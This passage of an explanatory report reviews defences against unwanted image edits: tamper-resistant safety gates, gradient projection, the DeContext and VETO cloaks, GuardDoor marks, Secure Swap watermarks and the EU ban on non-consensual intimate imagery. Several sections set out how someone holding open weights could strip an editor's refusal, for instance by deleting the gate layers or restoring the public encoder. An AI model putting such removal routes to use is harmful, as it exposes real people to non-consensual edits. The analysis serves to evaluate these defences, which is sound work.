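*Gradient Immunity* assumes an unusual kind of release, in which users can train most of the weights but cannot tamper with a small safety-critical part. Huang, Zeng and colleagues list possible ways to protect that part: freezing it, encrypting it or merging it with its neighbours. They exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain it, because they assume this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning.

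Ordinary open weights do not meet this condition. The cubic layer and inverse adapter together return the signal they received, so an attacker who removes both gets a model with practically the same outputs. The rest of the model needs no repair, unlike an editor whose weights have adapted to an identity layer. The blocking rule acts only during training, so the attacker can leave it out of their own software, and they can also undo any freezing.

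The paper's most specific proposed defense is merging, in which the developer would train one new block to replace both the inverse adapter and the transformer layer after it. That block would depend on the rescaled signal from the cubic layer, so deleting the cubic layer would disrupt the model. The attacker would then have to retrain the block or reconstruct the two parts it replaced.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues call this a preliminary feasibility check and report no attempt to break it. In the models they used for the main tests, the gate comes after the last transformer layer, so there is no next layer to merge it with. The developer would have to move the gate earlier, which the main tests do not cover. A merged block might make the gate harder to remove, but nobody has measured how much harder.

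### What a provider can do in its own service

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself is much better placed to block or divert these updates. Black Forest Labs launched such a service for FLUX Pro in January 2025. According to Black Forest Labs' *Announcing the FLUX Pro Finetuning API* (2025), customers could supply pictures of subjects the model did not know, including specific people. The technical page Black Forest Labs' *generate an image with flux [pro] finetune* shows that they could then request images by giving the ID of their own version. They therefore did not need the weights. Black Forest Labs deprecated the service on 31 October 2025, according to CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of flux-finetune*, a reseller's page.

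A provider in this position can project every gradient, route requests to different copies and prevent customers from changing a gate. It loses that control over any version whose weights it lets customers download.

If the provider can recognise that a customer has uploaded photos of a protected person, a simpler defence against deliberate attacks is to reject the photos before training. A decoy adds little to this and gives the attacker a working copy. A gate that sets gradients to zero is more useful when a few forbidden photos are mixed with hundreds of permitted ones, because the model can still learn from the rest.

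Rejecting photos does not prevent permitted portraits from accidentally damaging the refusal. Projection looks more promising for this problem. It was originally meant to preserve what a model already knows, so a provider could use it to preserve the refusal. The provider would record the signals that photos of protected people produce in each layer, derive the protected directions from them, and remove those directions from every update during a customer's fine-tuning. The layers would then keep responding in those directions as they did when the refusal worked. With LoRA, the provider would have to make the added matrix A return zero for the protected signals from the start. Otherwise, training the other matrix, B, could change the response.

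This would make the model harder to adapt to ordinary faces, because their signals lie partly in the protected directions. A customer who trained the editor on a relative or lookalike of a protected person might find that it learned the face slowly or incompletely, and a longer list of protected people would probably affect more customers. Aladawi and colleagues warn that protecting too many directions in a diffusion model can prevent any useful fine-tuning.

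No one appears to have tested whether projection preserves a refusal to edit protected people. A provider could test this by fine-tuning two copies of its editor on the same customer portraits, one with projection and one without. It would then compare how often each copy still refuses to edit protected people and how well each has learned the faces in the portraits. The refusal test would include photos that the provider did not use to choose the protected directions.

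## Which protections still work when the refusal has been removed?

A cloak on a photograph still works after someone removes an editing model's refusal, because the cloak is in the photograph, not the model. Laws also still apply. Protections that rely on a trained part of the model are open to the same kind of attack as the refusal. Keeping the weights private stops outsiders from altering the model, so they can't remove the refusal.

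### Keeping the weights private

If a company offers its editor only as an online service, outsiders cannot alter the editor's layers, although a doctored photo may still get past the refusal. Grebe and colleagues note that hosted services can also moderate requests and help trace pictures with tools such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, but that someone who runs an open-weight editor on their own computer avoids both.

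Offering the model only as a hosted service disadvantages researchers and users outside the company. Researchers can send photos to the service but cannot inspect the model to see how its refusal works or how easily it breaks. Users have to upload private portraits to the company, can adapt the editor only as far as the company allows, and lose it if the company shuts it down.

Offering a fine-tuning service removes part of the protection, because customers' pictures change the weights, but the provider can still test each version before anyone uses it. The provider could let customers download their LoRA matrices but not a complete fine-tuned editor, because the matrices are of little use without the private weights they modify.

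Keeping the weights private also protects people only from edits made with that company's editor. Capable open-weight editors are already available, and protection from those cannot depend on the editor's provider.

### How a cloak disrupts an edit

Recent editors such as FLUX.2 divide the instruction, the user's photo and the picture they are generating into small units called tokens. Each attention layer updates every token with information from the others. Attention weights, which add up to 1 for each token being updated, set how much information comes from each source. To reproduce someone's eye, the tokens for the eye in the new picture need information from the eye in the photo. A cloak can disrupt this by changing the photo's pixels slightly.

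Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, first tested the idea inside FLUX.1 Kontext, an open editor from the generation before FLUX.2. When they deleted the attention links from the new picture to the photo, the editor followed the text prompt and ignored the photo. Their cloak, DeContext, aims for the same result without touching the model. It reduces this quantity:

r = average, over the new picture's tokens, of their total attention to the photo

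A program adjusts the pixels 800 times, each time to lower r, and limits how much any pixel can change. The owner cannot know what edit somebody will request, so the program picks a random instruction from a pool of 60 for each adjustment. It concentrates on the early steps of generation and the layers where the photo has the most influence.

Shen and colleagues tested a cloak on photos of 50 people from each of two face collections. With the prompt "a photo of this person", the cloak lowered the average ArcFace similarity between the original and generated faces from 0.79 to 0.12 in one collection and from 0.78 to 0.16 in the other. The editor still produced a realistic face, but of somebody else. When the researchers halved the permitted pixel change, the scores were 0.36 and 0.40, so a fainter cloak left much more of the likeness.

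How far the score fell also depended on the instruction. It fell from 0.60 to 0.14 for adding glasses, but only from 0.72 to 0.36 for showing the person looking at a mirror. DeContext worked about as well on a second editor, Step1X-Edit, where the score for adding glasses fell from 0.62 to 0.13.

VETO, the cloak that Grebe and colleagues designed, does not try to reduce attention to the photo. It tries to spread that attention so evenly that the editor cannot pick out any detail. The measure of spread is entropy:

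H = −Σ A · log A

A stands for the attention weights between the photo and the new picture. VETO raises the entropy of these weights, H, both for attention from the photo to the picture and for attention from the picture to the photo. Suppose a token divides its attention among four parts of the photo. If the weights are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, H is 0.17, and the token gets nearly all its information from one part. If all four weights are 0.25, H is 1.39, and the token gets an average of the four parts, which is useless for drawing an eye.

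Grebe and colleagues argue that lowering total attention, as DeContext does, can leave the remaining attention focused on the most informative parts. They tested this by replacing VETO's aim with DeContext's and changing no other settings. The share of successful edits rose by 5 percentage points on FLUX.2 and by 19 on FIBO-Edit.

They also compared the complete cloaks on their 300 edits of synthetic pictures. The table shows the percentage of edits that human raters judged successful, so a lower percentage means better protection.

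| Cloak | FLUX.2 | FIBO-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 72% |
| DeContext | 44% | 27% |
| VETO | 4% | 15% |

On FLUX.2, VETO did this with much less visible change to the photo than DeContext. It moved each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, while DeContext's setting allowed up to 32. On FIBO-Edit, the visible changes were about equal. VETO's designers ran the comparison. DeContext did better in one of their other tests, which used ordinary edits on FIBO-Edit: 17% of edits succeeded on photos protected by DeContext, compared with 22% for VETO.

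### Cloaks on altered models

Removing a refusal doesn't necessarily change how an editor alters a photo, so a cloak should still work afterwards. The best evidence comes from a test by Grebe and colleagues, who computed cloaks for a compressed version of FLUX.2 and used the same cloaked pictures on four other versions. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge whether each edit had succeeded.

| Version of FLUX.2 | Successful edits, no cloak | Successful edits, VETO |
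|---|---|---|
| Compressed version used to compute the cloaks | 81.0% | 3.3% |
| Full-precision version | 76.7% | 6.0% |
| Distilled version, made with LoRA | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| Version fine-tuned with LoRA for a painting style | 66.7% | 1.3% |
| klein 4B, a smaller model from the same family | 70.0% | 4.3% |

The cloaks still worked after distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, usually to run faster. They also worked after fine-tuning for the style of the painter Berthe Morisot. More surprisingly, they worked on klein 4B, which is not derived directly from the model used to compute them.

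None of these versions was made to defeat cloaks. Someone who holds the weights could try to train an editor to read cloaked photos correctly, and if that worked, it would affect every photo with a similar cloak. This attack would probably take more effort than using an uncloaked photo of the same person, but the photo's owner could not update the cloak on copies already in circulation. In their survey of protective alterations, Zhang and colleagues write that claims of protection most often fail against opponents who know the method, and that most studies test only static or weakly adaptive opponents.

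A cloak may not work on an editor it wasn't computed for. DeContext and VETO both need access to an editor's weights to compute the cloak, and Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to improve transfer to editors they cannot inspect. Grebe and colleagues show that one cloak can cover two known editors. With a stronger cloak computed for both, 1.7% of edits succeeded on FLUX.2 and 7.7% on FIBO-Edit, according to the automatic judge. This doesn't show that the cloak would work on an editor released later. Processing an image can also weaken its cloak.

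Cloaking can't protect photos that have already been published without it. Since an editor needs only one usable photo, cloaking new portraits does little for a president who already has many online. It could do more for a private person with few pictures online, if friends and employers don't post uncloaked ones.

### GuardDoor's marked photos

*GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025) splits the protection between the photo and the model. The owner sends a photo to the editing model's provider, which returns a copy with an invisible mark. The provider has also trained the model's image encoder, which compresses photos for the diffusion network, to treat any marked photo as a black picture. Edits of marked photos then come out black or otherwise meaningless, while unmarked photos can be edited as before.

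To make the mark, the provider passes the photo through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. The rebuilt copy looks the same to a person but contains a faint pattern that depends on the photo's content. This makes it harder for someone to learn the mark from one picture and subtract it from another. The provider then trains the encoder to minimise:

L = ‖D(E(x)) − x‖ + α · ‖E(R(x)) − E(black)‖

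E is the encoder, D is the fixed decoder, and R(x) is the rebuilt copy of photo x. The first term preserves normal editing. The second makes a marked photo produce the same signals as a black picture, so the diffusion network receives no information about the person's face. α sets the balance between the two terms.

Zeng and colleagues tested GuardDoor with Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 200 celebrity photos and 200 paintings. GPT-4o rated the protection from 0 to 10, with higher scores for spoiled edits. GuardDoor scored 9.98, compared with 5.6 and 6.1 for two older cloaks, PhotoGuard and EditShield. After five kinds of image processing, its lowest score on these pictures was 7.2, still above either cloak's score on unprocessed pictures. Marking a photo took 0.03 seconds, whereas the older methods took 1.7 and 11.8 seconds because they compute a separate cloak for each photo.

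This choice of mark could make the protected editor refuse to edit pictures that its users have just made with it. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1's own autoencoder, and pictures generated with that model pass through the same decoder, so they probably carry a similar pattern.

Someone who has the weights can easily defeat GuardDoor. The provider changes only the encoder, so the decoder and diffusion network still work with the original encoder, which is public for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Restoring the original encoder would bring back normal editing without any training. The GuardDoor experiments did not test this, since they only included attacks that change the picture.

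The method makes more sense for a provider that keeps its weights private. Customers then have no direct access to the encoder, and their fine-tuning cannot weaken its response to marked photos if the provider keeps it fixed. This is an advantage over a refusal spread through weights that fine-tuning can change. But each provider has to take part, because the mark works only in editors trained to recognise it.

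### Secure Swap's watermark

Besides its refusal layer, Secure Swap watermarks its swaps of ordinary faces. Dai and colleagues report that their method can detect the watermarks of different models, so an investigator could trace a fake to the model that produced it. The watermark does not prevent the swap, and it helps the victim only after somebody has found the picture and checked it.

The watermark could still be useful after a removal attack. If the attack made the model treat a protected face like any other, the swap might come out with a watermark, as ordinary swaps do. An attacker who knew this would want to remove the watermark too, and how hard that is depends on what Dai and colleagues mean when they call its encoder "detachable". If the encoder adds the mark in a separate step after the swap, anyone who runs the model can skip that step. If the face-swap model itself has learned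 to produce marked pictures, the attacker has to change its weights, which takes more work.

The Secure Swap abstract gives no separate figure for how well the watermark survives attacks on the model's weights. In earlier tests on image classifiers, one kind of ownership watermark survived fine-tuning intact and another largely disappeared. A missing watermark doesn't show whether a picture was face-swapped, because most face-swap tools never add one.

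### The EU ban on non-consensual intimate imagery

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited anyone from marketing, putting into service or using certain AI systems that make sexual images of real people. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added the ban to the Act in July 2026. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), it covers systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their freely given consent. A second new prohibition covers child sexual abuse material.

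The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that changing existing material is not manipulation if the change neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor alters the nature of the sexual activity shown. Brightening an existing nude photo would therefore presumably fall outside the ban.

Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the EU's ban on apps built to undress people also covers services without sufficient protection against such misuse and the deliberate use of AI for these purposes. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) describes a duty on providers to include robust technical safeguards. It also cites Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority, who says the rules concern a system's purpose and use, not the technology itself.

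If somebody else has removed a model's safeguards, how the ban applies probably depends on each person's role. Someone who strips the safeguards from an image editor and uses it to undress a colleague seems to fall under the ban on use. Someone who offers the altered editor to others for that purpose seems to be placing a prohibited system on the market or putting it into service.

The original developer's position is less clear. A developer who released an editor with no protection against such images would have a weak defence. One whose safeguards worked at release could argue that they were sufficient, but a regulator might reply that a safeguard anyone can remove in a few minutes is not. This matters most for open weights, where removal is easiest. The European Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for how the bans apply, according to The Brussels Times'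 *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), so the interpretation could still change.

The ban also covers only some of the harms that a list of protected people is meant to prevent. It does not apply to a fake video of a president announcing a surrender, for example, because the video contains no intimate imagery. The ban does not appear to require such a list either, since a developer could try to comply by blocking sexual edits of everyone.

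Fines for breaches can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court. On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services.

Enforcement started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires. Large fines may persuade a company with European customers to strengthen its safeguards, but they are much less of a threat to an anonymous user who shares an altered model from outside the EU.
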